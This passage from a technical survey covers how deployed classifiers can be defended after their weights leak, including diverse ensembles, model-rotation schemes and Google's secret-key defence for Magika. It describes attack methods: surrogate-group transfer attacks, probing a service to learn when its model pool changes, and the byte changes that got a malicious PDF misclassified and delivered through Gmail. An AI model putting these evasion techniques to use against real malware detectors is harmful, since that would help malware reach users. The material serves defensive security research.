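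Such a combination might reject more legitimate inputs, because the jointly trained models were less accurate. On CIFAR10, accuracy on ordinary images was 84% for TRS, 86% for the disjoint models and 91% for Neo. On ImageNet, it was 68%, 72% and 79%. Abdelnabi and Fritz had reported no loss of accuracy on CIFAR10, so the loss may depend on how carefully the owner tunes the training.

### Why joint training suits an ensemble better than a series

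These methods train all the models at once, so the owner has to know in advance how many are needed. That is possible for an ensemble, but an owner who replaces stolen versions does not know how many thefts will occur. If all eight models in a set are stolen, the owner has to train a new set, and nothing in the original training makes the new models differ from the stolen ones.

The penalties also cover only pairs of versions. In the simple model of group-based attacks, if the gradients of every pair have a cosine of 0.1, an attack built from seven leaked versions has a cosine of 0.21 with the gradient of the eighth. An ensemble's designer has less reason to worry about this, because the attacker must fool the whole group rather than a member they have never seen. An owner who fixes the order of deployment in advance could also penalize each version for being fooled by group-based attacks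 on its predecessors. For eight versions, this means seven groups, compared with 28 pairs, though attacking the larger groups would take more computation.

The time and memory needed for training grow quickly with the number of pairs of models. DVERGE took 10.5 hours to train three small networks, compared with one hour for ordinary training. When training five or more models, Abdelnabi and Fritz compared only three randomly chosen models at each step, partly to save time and memory. With eight models, each pair is compared at only about 11% of the steps. They increased training from 75 passes through the data to 130, which makes up for only part of the difference.

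Optimised hidden training, which avoids some of these problems, beat TRS in Ding and colleagues' eight-version test. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) returns to DVERGE's objective in a study of how to defend a group of models.

### Robust models share weaknesses

Adversarial training makes each version harder to attack, but it also pushes every version toward the same robust features, which can make their remaining weaknesses more alike.

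*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) measured this on many network architectures, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. For the main comparison, it computed untargeted attacks on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, using both versions of each. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and were run on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the remaining accuracy, so a lower number means that more attacks transferred.

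| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary model | 48.1% | 32.9% |

These figures support replacing a leaked ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. But if the adversarially trained model leaks too, attacks computed on it work well against both ordinary and adversarially trained successors.

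The test has the flaw that Wang and colleagues criticised, because a large untargeted change can damage an image for any model. However, the two figures for adversarially trained targets come from the same networks and the same budget, so general damage alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 35 percentage points between them.

Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect in July 2026 with a budget of 4/255. They attacked four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. On average, PGD succeeded 30% of the time against the model used to compute the attack and 5.8% of the time against the others. In their test of ordinary networks, the figures were 100% and 2.8%. Adversarially trained versions would therefore limit the damage from a theft the owner fails to notice. Attacks might transfer between them somewhat more often, though both transfer rates are low at this budget.

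The result is much worse for purifiers, which try to remove an attack from an image before it reaches a classifier. Wang and colleagues tested eight, including blurring filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then reconstruct it. They put each one in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. They computed the attacks through a simplified diffusion purifier that was not one of the eight, and averaged the gradient over several runs to account for that purifier's randomness.

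These attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at 4/255, including against the classifier with no purifier. Against the eight purifiers alone, the average was 79.5%, with a range from 58.0% to 96.2%. PGD attacks that ignored the purifiers succeeded only 16% of the time against the same eight.

In this test the attacker knew the classifier, which never changed. Wang and colleagues point out that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, since attacks computed through a simple blurring filter succeeded less than 14% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. Still, the experiment resembles a case where an owner keeps using a leaked classifier and puts a new purifier in front of it. It is less informative about an owner who also replaces the classifier.

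Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for diverse weaknesses as well as robustness. Yang and colleagues had already tried to combine the two by adding adversarial training to DVERGE. The table shows the accuracy of their eight-network ensembles on CIFAR10, with an attack budget of 0.03.

| Training | Ordinary images | Transfer attacks | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
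| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| Both | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

The combination resisted transfer attacks slightly better than adversarial training alone and classified more ordinary images correctly, but it was weaker against white-box attacks. Yang and colleagues think the networks have a limited capacity to learn, which must be split between robust features and varied fragile ones. The combination might suit an owner who detects thefts quickly, but an owner who doubts that the alarms are reliable would do better with adversarial training alone.

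### When a new version fails where the old one did not

Another drawback of making versions fail on different inputs is that the new version will get some inputs wrong that the old one got right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for routine updates. A *negative flip* is an input that only the old model classifies correctly. A *robustness negative flip* is an input for which no attack within the budget fooled the old model, but an attack computed on the new model succeeds.

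Two model versions can have the same average accuracy but make different errors. If two CIFAR10 versions are each 91.4% accurate, the share of negative flips, inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, could be anywhere from zero to 8.6%. If their errors were independent, it would be 7.9%. After an update, a moderation service could therefore block harmless pictures it used to accept, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

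Robustness flips are less urgent after a theft, because the attacker cannot compute gradients on the new version. They matter more if that version leaks too, or if the attacker can train a good imitation of it.

Angioni and colleagues found that some image classifiers with better overall robustness than their predecessors were still open to attacks on inputs that the older models had handled safely. To limit this, they train the new model f with the objective

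$$\min_f\sum_i\max_{x_i'}\left[\gamma L(y_i,f(x_i'))+\alpha D(f,f_{\text{src}})+\beta\, I_i\, D(f,f_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The inner maximum finds the worst attack on each training image, as in adversarial training. D is half the squared difference between two models' raw scores on the attacked image. The α term keeps the new model close to f_src, an improved model that the owner has already trained. The β term keeps it close to the old model, but only where the old model still labels the attacked image correctly (Iᵢ = 1). In experiments, this method improved accuracy and robustness while producing fewer flips of both kinds than the methods it was compared with.

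The β term applies only where the old model gives the correct label, so it does not directly copy the mistakes a thief would exploit. An owner replacing a leaked version similarly wants the new model to keep the old one's correct labels and change its wrong ones.

In practice, the method would probably still make the versions more alike. If the new model matches the old one's scores at many points around an image, it also matches how those scores change between points, so the two models have matching gradients there. A thief with a slightly larger budget could follow the old gradient past the region where the old model was right, and might also cross the new model's boundary. Counting robustness flips would not reveal this, because it uses a fresh attack on each model, while a thief reuses attacks computed on the old one.

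An owner with a pool of candidates could limit ordinary negative flips without copying the old model's scores. The owner could count each candidate's flips on a validation set, discard the candidates with too many, and then choose the remaining candidate that best resists the old attacks. If half of 50 candidates failed the first check, and attack success rates were normally distributed and unrelated to the flips, the success rate against the best remaining candidate would be about 1.97 standard deviations below the average, compared with 2.25 for the best of all 50.

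## Rotating among a pool of models

Rotation schemes keep changing the model in service, whereas an owner who waits for a theft before replacing a model may leave the same target in place for months. Their designers mostly assumed an attacker who queries the service or holds a related model. They protect much less against a thief who has copied the whole pool.

### MTDeep: picking a model at random

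Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, propose keeping several networks in service and picking one at random for each image. The owner has to decide how often to use each network, and they treat this decision as a game. The owner moves first by fixing the probabilities. The attacker works these out by watching the service, then picks whichever attack does best against the mixture. (Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.)

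One experiment used fast gradient sign attacks computed on networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows how often the attacks fooled two of these networks, a convolutional network (CNN) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN).

| Network that answers | Attack computed on the CNN | Attack computed on the HRNN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.37% | 25.35% |
| HRNN | 64.28% | 90.35% |

Suppose the owner uses only these two networks and picks the CNN with probability p. The success rates of the two attacks, in per cent, are then

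$$88.37p+64.28(1-p)=64.28+24.09p$$

$$25.35p+90.35(1-p)=90.35-65.00p$$

Using the CNN more often makes the second attack less successful but the first more so. The attacker will choose the more successful attack, so the owner does best when both succeed equally often, at p = 26.07/89.09, or about 0.29. The CNN then answers 29% of queries and the HRNN 71%, and either attack succeeds 71.3% of the time. The attacker would succeed 76.3% of the time with an even split and 88.4% if the owner always used the CNN.

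The experiment also included a third network, which lowered the rate only to about 70%. On ImageNet, with six networks, MTDeep classified 42% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone. The full game also accounts for legitimate users, so an owner who expects few attacks will mostly use the most accurate network.

Picking networks with equal probability can be worse than not rotating. After adversarial training of the three digit-recognition networks, the strongest attack fooled the CNN 20% of the time, but fooled an even mixture 23% of the time because it included a weaker network. The best mixture, by the same calculation as above, lowers the attacker's success rate to 16%. The figures for the strongest attack come from only 20 images, so the exact values are unreliable.

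### fMTD: new models on every device

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, were concerned with driver-assistance cameras. Every car of a given type leaves the factory with the same model, so an attacker who extracts it from one car can attack them all. Under their scheme, fMTD, each device makes its own models:

1. The device copies the factory model and adds random noise to its parameters.
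2. It retrains the copy on stored training data until accuracy stops improving.
3. It repeats this to make a set of "fork" models, 20 by default.
4. It runs each input through the forks and returns the most common label.
5. If the forks disagree too much, it treats the input as an attack and can ask the driver to check.

fMTD resembles giving users disjoint copies of a classifier, but each device can keep making new forks and retiring the oldest. A small Nvidia board took about 45 minutes to make 20 forks for recognising road signs. With the best settings, fMTD correctly labelled 98% of attacks on CIFAR10 and on road signs.

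Those attacks were weak because Song and colleagues set the CW attack to stop as soon as it fooled the factory model. The resulting examples fooled a single newly trained network only 17% of the time on CIFAR10 and about 7% of the time on digits and road signs. Shan and colleagues likewise found that attacks that barely cross the leaked model's boundary seldom transfer. More attacks transferred when Song and colleagues allowed larger changes on CIFAR10, but they kept the weak setting because people notice larger changes more easily.

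Song and colleagues also assumed that the attacker has the factory model and the training data and knows how devices make forks. Such an attacker could make 20 forks of their own and compute a group-based attack on them. These forks would come from the same random process as the car's, so the attack should transfer well to the car's forks. Song and colleagues, however, computed their attacks only on the factory model.

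The alarm also flags ordinary inputs. When any disagreement counted as an attack, it flagged more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR10 images. For road signs, a false positive rate of 4% was enough to stop nearly all attacks if a person checked each flagged sign, which means one unnecessary check for every 25 ordinary signs. To save computation, the device can start with three random forks and add more only while the forks disagree. This method used an average of 3 to 8 forks per input, depending on the threshold.

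### Morphence: a pool that expires

*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) answers queries from a pool of ten models and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 queries. It makes each model by adding noise to a base model's parameters and retraining the result on rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed images. Some of the ten also receive adversarial training. All ten models process each input, and Morphence returns the most confident prediction.

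The table compares Morphence's accuracy with that of a single adversarially trained model. For CIFAR10, eight of the ten models in each pool were adversarially trained.

| Attack | Digits, single model | Digits, Morphence | CIFAR10, single model | CIFAR10, Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 99.0% | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Fast gradient sign | 42.4% | 71.4% | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 44.5% |
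| SPSA | 59.4% | 97.8% | 59.1% | 60.9% |

The large gains against CW are hard to interpret. The attacker had white-box access to Morphence's base model but not to the pool that answered the queries. The single model's near-zero scores suggest that the attacker had direct access to that model. SPSA gives a fairer comparison because it estimates gradients by querying each defence. Against SPSA, Morphence did far better than the single model on digits but gained less than two percentage points on CIFAR10.

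*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) adds a detector that sends suspicious inputs to the adversarially trained models and the rest to the ordinary ones. A thief who copied the pool from the serving machine would probably get the detector too.

A short expiry takes a lot of training. Amich and Eshete recommend a query budget Q that satisfies

$$K\,Q\,T_q > T_n$$

where K is the number of spare pools, T_q the time to answer a query and T_n the time to make a new pool. This ensures that the spares last until the next pool is ready. But the owner may use up nearly K pools in that time and make only one, so the stock will shrink. To continue indefinitely, the owner needs Q·T_q to be at least T_n, or must train several pools at once.

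A service with a million queries a day would need 1,000 pools, or 10,000 models, every day. At the speed the Nvidia board made road-sign forks, this would take about 16 boards running around the clock, and more with adversarial training. An owner could set a much higher query budget, but an attacker would then have longer to study each pool.

### StratDef and tests on malware detectors

Malware detectors often represent a program as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. An attacker can change a feature only if the malware still works afterward. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) is a rotation scheme for this setting that chooses models by how well they withstand simulated attacks.

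In StratDef, the owner trains many candidate models of different kinds, including neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines. The owner scores each candidate at several intensities of attack, adding to the score for accuracy and subtracting for false alarms and missed malware. The owner keeps either the five best candidates at each intensity or the best of each kind. For every query, StratDef picks one of these models at random. One option is to set the probabilities by rank, so that four models would answer 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of queries. Rashid and Such report that StratDef raised accuracy by more than 50% in the most adverse conditions. The attackers in their tests had the training data or could send queries, but did not have StratDef's models.

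In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such later tested StratDef, MTDeep, Morphence and DeepMTD (a later form of fMTD) on Android and Windows malware. The attackers again had query access or training data but no stolen models. For transfer attacks, the attacker trained several substitute models of different kinds and sent only examples that fooled most of them, much like the "cautious" attacker in Ding and colleagues' experiments. These attacks evaded some detectors about 96% of the time on both Android datasets. On the Windows dataset, where the attacker could add features but not remove them, attackers with only query access succeeded at most 53% of the time. Attackers with the training data evaded the weaker defences there more than 95% of the time, though most of the defences resisted them. Attacks that used repeated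 queries generally evaded detection more often than transfer attacks.

Two of the four defences, MTDeep and DeepMTD, hardly varied in practice. MTDeep's game had a solution in which a single model answered every query, which happens when one model is the best choice against all the listed attacks. DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and its answers barely changed. An example that evaded either defence once evaded it in all 100 repeated attempts.

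StratDef did best against transfer attacks, although Rashid and Such were testing their own design. On some datasets, examples that evaded it once did so again only about half the time. But an attacker can resend the same file and hope for a different model. If each attempt succeeds 53% of the time, five attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success.

Having more models did not reliably help, but defences that mixed different kinds of model tended to do better. Rashid and Such therefore recommend diverse pools, along with checks that the models actually change and monitoring for suspicious sequences of queries.

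### What rotation does to repeated probing

Rotation is most useful against an attacker who has to learn about the models by querying them. The attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing a model's scores on slightly different inputs. Suppose two models have losses of 1.00 and 1.20 on an input, and a small change to the input raises each loss by 0.01. If the first model scores the original input and the second scores the changed one, the attacker sees a difference of 0.21 and cannot tell that only 0.01 of it came from the change.

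More queries reduce this noise. When the owner picks models at random, the average of many scores approaches the average over the pool, and a group-based attack follows the gradient of that average. Rotation therefore slows probing, but an attacker with enough queries can still find a useful direction unless the pool changes first.

Replacing the pool helps only if the new models have different weaknesses. Amich and Eshete computed SPSA attacks by querying one Morphence pool, then tried the successful examples on the next four pools. On digits, 87% of them failed, but on CIFAR10 only 21% did. All the pools came from the same base model, which probably explains much of the transfer. The attacks also had a perturbation budget of 0.3, ten times the one Ding and colleagues used for CIFAR10, and changes that large can fool many models for unrelated reasons.

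An attacker may also be able to find out when the pool changes. Rashid and Such sent the same input to Morphence thousands of times and inferred the query budget from when the answer changed. An attacker who knows the budget can finish an attack before the pool expires. Rashid and Such therefore advise owners not to let users' queries alone determine when the models change.

### When a thief has the whole pool

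Suppose a thief has copied every model in a pool, and the owner picks model i with probability pᵢ. The chance that an adversarial example succeeds on a single query is the total probability of the models it fools:

$$P(\text{success})=\sum_{i\,:\,\text{example fools model } i} p_i$$

If the owner picks one of ten models at random, with equal probability, and no example fools more than one of them, the attacker succeeds at most 10% of the time. An example that fools all ten always succeeds, even though the attacker doesn't know which model the owner picked.

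In the MTDeep game, Sengupta and colleagues gave the attacker a separate attack for each network, which comes close to assuming a stolen pool, but they included no attack computed on several networks together. Suppose a joint attack could fool the CNN and the HRNN 85% of the time each (a made-up figure). The owner could not then get the attacker's success rate below 85% with any mixture, compared with 88.4% for the CNN alone. Rotation would lower the rate by about 3 percentage points instead of 17.

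Song and colleagues noted that an attacker might find an example that misleads every model in a pool as small as MTDeep's. This can also happen with larger pools. More than 90% of Ding and colleagues' group-based attacks on CIFAR10 fooled all seven leaked versions, even though the owner had selected those versions to differ.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the usual adaptation of PGD makes this kind of random choice look safer than it is. Their attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change to the input only if it lowers the ensemble's expected accuracy. Under this attack, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

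A stolen pool would affect the other schemes differently. To get a wrong label from 20 fMTD forks, an attacker may have to fool 11 of them, and must make all 20 agree on the wrong label to avoid the strictest alarm. Morphence would be much easier to fool because it returns the answer with the highest confidence. One model that gives the wrong label 99.9% confidence would override nine that give the right label 98%, so the attacker might need to fool only the weakest model in the pool. None of the experiments on fMTD, Morphence or StratDef described above gave the attacker the pool.

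The simple gradient model used earlier for group-based attacks, with a and b as the squared lengths of each gradient's shared and private parts, allows a comparison with replacement. There, the average gradient of n stolen models had a cosine of a/√(a + b/n) with the gradient of a new version. With the gradient of a model in the stolen pool, the cosine is

$$\frac{a+b/n}{\sqrt{a+b/n}}=\sqrt{a+\frac{b}{n}}$$

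because that model's private part is also in the average. With a = 0.2, the values are:

| Stolen models, n | Cosine with a model in the pool | Cosine with a new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

A larger pool is harder to attack all at once, because the attacker must spread the perturbation budget over the private part of each member. But a thief who steals a larger pool also learns more about any later version made in the same way. An owner who deploys an eleventh model after losing a pool of ten is therefore in a worse position than one who has lost a single version.

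### Rotation compared with replacement

The table assumes that a rotating pool sits on one serving machine, and that under replacement only the current version does.

| | Rotation | Replacement after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Secret before a breach | The pool's parameters and which model will answer | The current version's parameters |
| Lost in one breach | Every model in the pool | The current version, plus earlier ones if Neo's filter is in use |
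| Still secret afterwards | Which model will answer, until the pool changes | The next version's parameters |
| If nobody notices | The thief has white-box access until the pool changes | The thief has white-box access to the live model indefinitely |
| Models run per query | One for MTDeep and StratDef, ten for Morphence, up to 20 for fMTD | One, plus one per leaked version with Neo's filter |
| Training | A pool at the start, and more pools if they expire | One model per leak, or a set of candidates |

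Rotation has a clear advantage when a theft goes unnoticed, provided the owner regularly adds models that were not on the breached machine. If the owner only switches among the stolen models, the thief still has a copy of whichever one is in use. Once the owner knows about a theft, replacement is the better response because the thief has no copy of the new model.

Random rotation can also give legitimate users inconsistent answers. In one test of StratDef, Rashid and Such found that its answers to the same inputs varied by an average of 5.7%. A clinic might not accept a diagnosis that changes when a doctor submits the same image twice.

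An owner could combine the two approaches by storing five models on five separately secured machines and sending each query to one of them at random. If a thief copies one model and nobody notices, attacks computed on it succeed about 1/5 + (4/5)t of the time, where t is the transfer rate, by the formula given earlier for copies distributed among users. With the 19% average transfer between Ding and colleagues' CIFAR10 versions, that is 35%, compared with nearly 100% if the stolen model answered every query. With the 86.6% transfer between Neo's versions, it is 89%, so rotation would hardly help. When the owner discovers the theft, they can withdraw the stolen model and keep the service running on the other four.

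This arrangement adds little computation per query, since only one model answers each time. But it requires five secure machines that do not share credentials, because an intruder who can log in to all five can steal every model in the pool.

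## Gmail's file-type classifier: replacing a model whose weights are public

In early 2024, Google published the parameters of Magika, a file-type classifier, while running the same parameters in Gmail. Anyone who downloaded the model had white-box access to part of Gmail's malware defence without stealing anything. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind attacked Magika, tested six defences, and helped Gmail's engineers deploy the last one.

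Magika reads 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and assigns the file one of 113 types, such as PDF or JavaScript. Gmail needs to know the type because its specialised malware scanners each handle one kind of file and take too many resources to run on every file. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, estimate that the scanners for Microsoft Office documents receive several million files a day that they would have missed without the classifier. They also warn that attackers could use the open model to find small changes to a file that fool it.

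An attacker who makes Magika misclassify a PDF may get the file sent to the wrong scanner, and then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner. The perturbation budget is the number of bytes changed, and each changed byte can take any value. Nasr and colleagues used the model's gradient to find influential bytes, tried new values for them, and kept the changes that worked best. On 1,130 test files, changing five bytes fooled the model about 90% of the time.

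Many of those changes would have broken the file, so the researchers repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes that do not affect how the file works, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, fooled it in 90% of cases.

They also sent one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to an account they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. They first had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner. A single file shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The success rates below count the classifier's wrong answers, not delivered malware.

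### Five defences that attackers could overcome

Google could keep the public model available and run a different, private one in Gmail. To test this, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how Google trains Magika, collects similar files, and uses them to train surrogate models. They gathered 20 million files for the attacker from VirusTotal and GitHub, the two sources Google had used for its 24 million training files.

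Attacks that changed ten bytes and were computed on one surrogate fooled a model trained with a different random seed 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a direct attack. As the attacker trained more surrogates and attacked them together, the success rate approached that of a direct attack.

Attacks from a single surrogate transferred less often when the private model had a different architecture. Training surrogates with varied numbers and sizes of layers raised the attacker's success rate again, but the researchers note that this does not guarantee success against an owner with a lot of computing power.

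The private model still read 1,536 bytes, but from secret positions shifted by up to a few hundred bytes. This greatly reduced transfer from a single surrogate. The attacker then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions, and attacks designed against the whole group succeeded against the private model more than 90% of the time. An attacker could also narrow down the secret positions by sending specially shifted files and watching how the private model classified them, which reduced the number of surrogates needed. Gmail doesn't show users the inferred file type, so probing the live service would probably be slower than in this test.

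**Adversarial training.** The researchers trained the private model on attacks computed on the public one, much as an owner could train a replacement on attacks computed on leaked versions. The private model resisted attacks up to the size used in training, but larger ones succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training used 10-byte attacks, and to below 90% with 15-byte attacks. Google's systems use Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week. If the two-point drop carried over to real traffic, Magika would misclassify two billion more of every 100 billion files.

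**Changing the public model.** The fifth defence comes from Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. The owner trains the public model f′ further, so that it stays accurate while its input gradients become less like those of the private model f:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{xe}}(f'(x),y)+\lambda\,C_s(x,y,f,f')$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In the Magika test, C_s was the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients, and λ set its weight. This reduced transfer from the public model without noticeably harming accuracy. But the attacker could use the same training to make many variants of the public model, and attacks on the group needed far fewer changed bytes. The method is also of little use after a theft, because the owner can't alter the copy the thief already has.

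### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence that Gmail adopted changes what the private model sees. It borrows from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. For each file, the system takes these steps:

1. It extracts the usual 1,536 bytes and divides them into 96 blocks.
2. It scrambles each block with one round of AES, using a secret key.
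3. It gives the scrambled bytes to the neural network, which identifies the file type.

The owner trains the network on files scrambled with the same key, so it learns to recognise file types in their scrambled form. The owner keeps the key and the trained parameters secret. The method is public, and Nasr and colleagues released code for it.

Full AES uses at least ten rounds, which would hide the patterns the network needs. In a standard round, changing one input byte changes four of the 16 bytes in its block, in a way that depends on the key. After a second round, all 16 change. The researchers found that accuracy fell significantly as they added rounds, but that one round was enough to disrupt attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly. They scrambled each block separately because linking the blocks, as some forms of AES do, also reduced accuracy.

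Two networks with different keys receive different inputs for the same file, so a byte change that pushes one toward a wrong answer may have an unrelated effect on the other. In the simple gradient model of group-based attacks, different keys reduce the part of the gradient that all versions share.

To test this, the researchers gave the attacker 512 surrogates, each with its own key and seed. Attacks that changed 50 bytes and targeted the whole group fooled the private model only 20% of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, while Magika takes about 5.8 milliseconds on one processor.

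The 20% figure could rise if an attacker changed more than 50 bytes. Most common binary formats allow over 1,000 harmless changes in the first 2,048 bytes, and the researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could use more of them. Enough random changes also fool the private model, so some of the 20% may be ordinary classification errors unrelated to the surrogates.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the public model gives an attacker "no advantage" against a private model with this kind of defence. That is a strong conclusion to draw from tests of one main attack strategy. They report no attempt to work out the key by probing, although probing had helped against the secret byte positions. They acknowledge that an attacker who can make many queries could get past the defence. The tests are more credible than most because one of the researchers is Carlini, who broke the trapdoor defence,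 but the designers were still testing their own work.

### Secret keys in image classifiers

Researchers had already tried secret keys on images. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) trained classifiers on images scrambled block by block. Their best CIFAR10 model correctly classified 92.3% of ordinary images, compared with 95.5% for a standard model. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, it correctly classified 91.5%. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) cites work in which using different keys reduced the transfer of attacks between models with the same architecture.

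These results suggest that an owner could give each version of an image classifier its own key, but they don't show how well the series would withstand attacks on several stolen versions. Nasr and colleagues are cautious about applying their method elsewhere. They think it works for Magika because file types differ so much that the network can still tell them apart after scrambling. A skin-lesion classifier depends on subtler patterns and might lose more accuracy.

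### Training the group instead of stealing it

In the replacement protocol, a thief gets one more version with each successful break-in, so the owner's first replacement faces an attack computed on a single model. A secret replacement for Magika, however, faces a group-based attack from its first day, because the attacker can train the whole group of models themselves.

Shan and colleagues rule out this situation in their assumptions about Neo. Their tests show how much an attacker's supply of data matters. When attackers with 10% of the training data trained surrogates on the stolen versions' outputs, fewer than 2% of attacks transferred in the skin-lesion and ImageNet tests. The attacker on Magika had an open model to copy and almost as many files as Google.

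Computation is the main resource the attacker needs. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika for 30 passes through the data, which took 6 days and 21 hours on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. They report very high accuracy after the first few passes, so an attacker could stop early. The table estimates the time needed on one such card.

| Surrogates | 30 passes each | One pass each |
|---|---|---|
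| 1 | 6.9 days | 5.5 hours |
| 512 | 9.6 years | 117 days |
| 4,096 | 77 years | 2.6 years |

An attacker can divide this work among many cards. At an assumed rental price of 50 cents per card per hour, 512 surrogates would cost about $42,000 with full training or $1,400 with one pass each. A well-funded criminal group could afford either, though surrogates trained for only one pass might produce weaker attacks.

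This attacker also leaves no trace of a break-in, so an owner who waits for a leak before making versions differ would act too late. If the task uses public data, the owner should test even the first private version against a large group of home-made surrogates.

### If the key leaks

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails against an attacker with full access to the system. They did not test changing the key after a leak, but their other results support some inferences about its effect.

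If only the key leaks, the attacker can train surrogates that use it. The scrambling then no longer distinguishes these surrogates from the private model. The remaining differences are much like those between models trained with different seeds, which attacks using a large group of surrogates mostly overcame. If the parameters leak as well, the attacker can attack the private model directly. A serving machine needs both the key and the parameters to classify a file, so a single breach would probably expose both.

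The owner can't switch to a new key without training a new network, because the old network has learned to read files scrambled with the old key. Training the original Magika took about a week on one card. Google's *Magika*, the project's public page, describes a dataset of about 100 million files for the current model, so one run with the same training settings and hardware would take roughly four weeks. Google could shorten this by using more cards, or avoid the wait by training spare models with different keys and storing them offline.

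A new key should restore most of the protection. The stolen model would give an attacker one more surrogate with a known key, and the attacker in the test already had 512. It might be an unusually good surrogate, because Google trained it on its own data. It would also be safer to train the new network from scratch, since a network adapted from the stolen one might keep some of its weaknesses.

*Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) describes a faster way to train image classifiers with secret keys. The owner starts with a pre-trained network and retrains only the layer that first processes the image and the layer that outputs the label. Nobody seems to have tried this on Magika. It would save computing time, but models with different keys would share most of their parameters, which could help attacks transfer between them.

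Google could also change the key on a schedule, without waiting for evidence of a leak. This would limit how long an undetected theft was useful and make attackers repeat any probing. It would do little against an attacker who relies on surrogates with random keys, because those surrogates would work about as well against the next key as against the current one.

### A practical goal

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be Gmail's "weakest link". They did not try to make it immune to adversarial examples, which researchers have failed to do for any classifier in more than a decade of work. Attackers usually choose the easiest route, so once another route is easier, further work on the classifier does little for users. Nasr and colleagues compare the secret key to other secrets that security engineers routinely rely on, such as the random memory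 layouts that make software harder to exploit.

This is a sensible goal for Gmail because it also checks files for known malware and uses extensions to block or route them. But the study does not measure how hard it is to get past those other checks, so it can't show that Magika is no longer the weakest part. The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, as the researchers acknowledge. The goal is less suitable for a classifier that works alone. If an insurer pays claims based on one model's classification of an image, that model is the weakest part however much the owner improves it.

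The researchers accept that publishing Magika may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also let people study a real system and develop a better defence. They published the defence but withheld the attack code, and say that none of their attacks still work on Gmail. Several of them helped create Magika, so they have an interest in defending its release. Google has continued to publish the model. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), which Google released a month after the study, reports more than a million downloads a month.

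Withdrawing the public model now would probably achieve little, because copies are widespread and attackers can train surrogates from public files. Keeping the design and training method secret from the start might have slowed attackers more.
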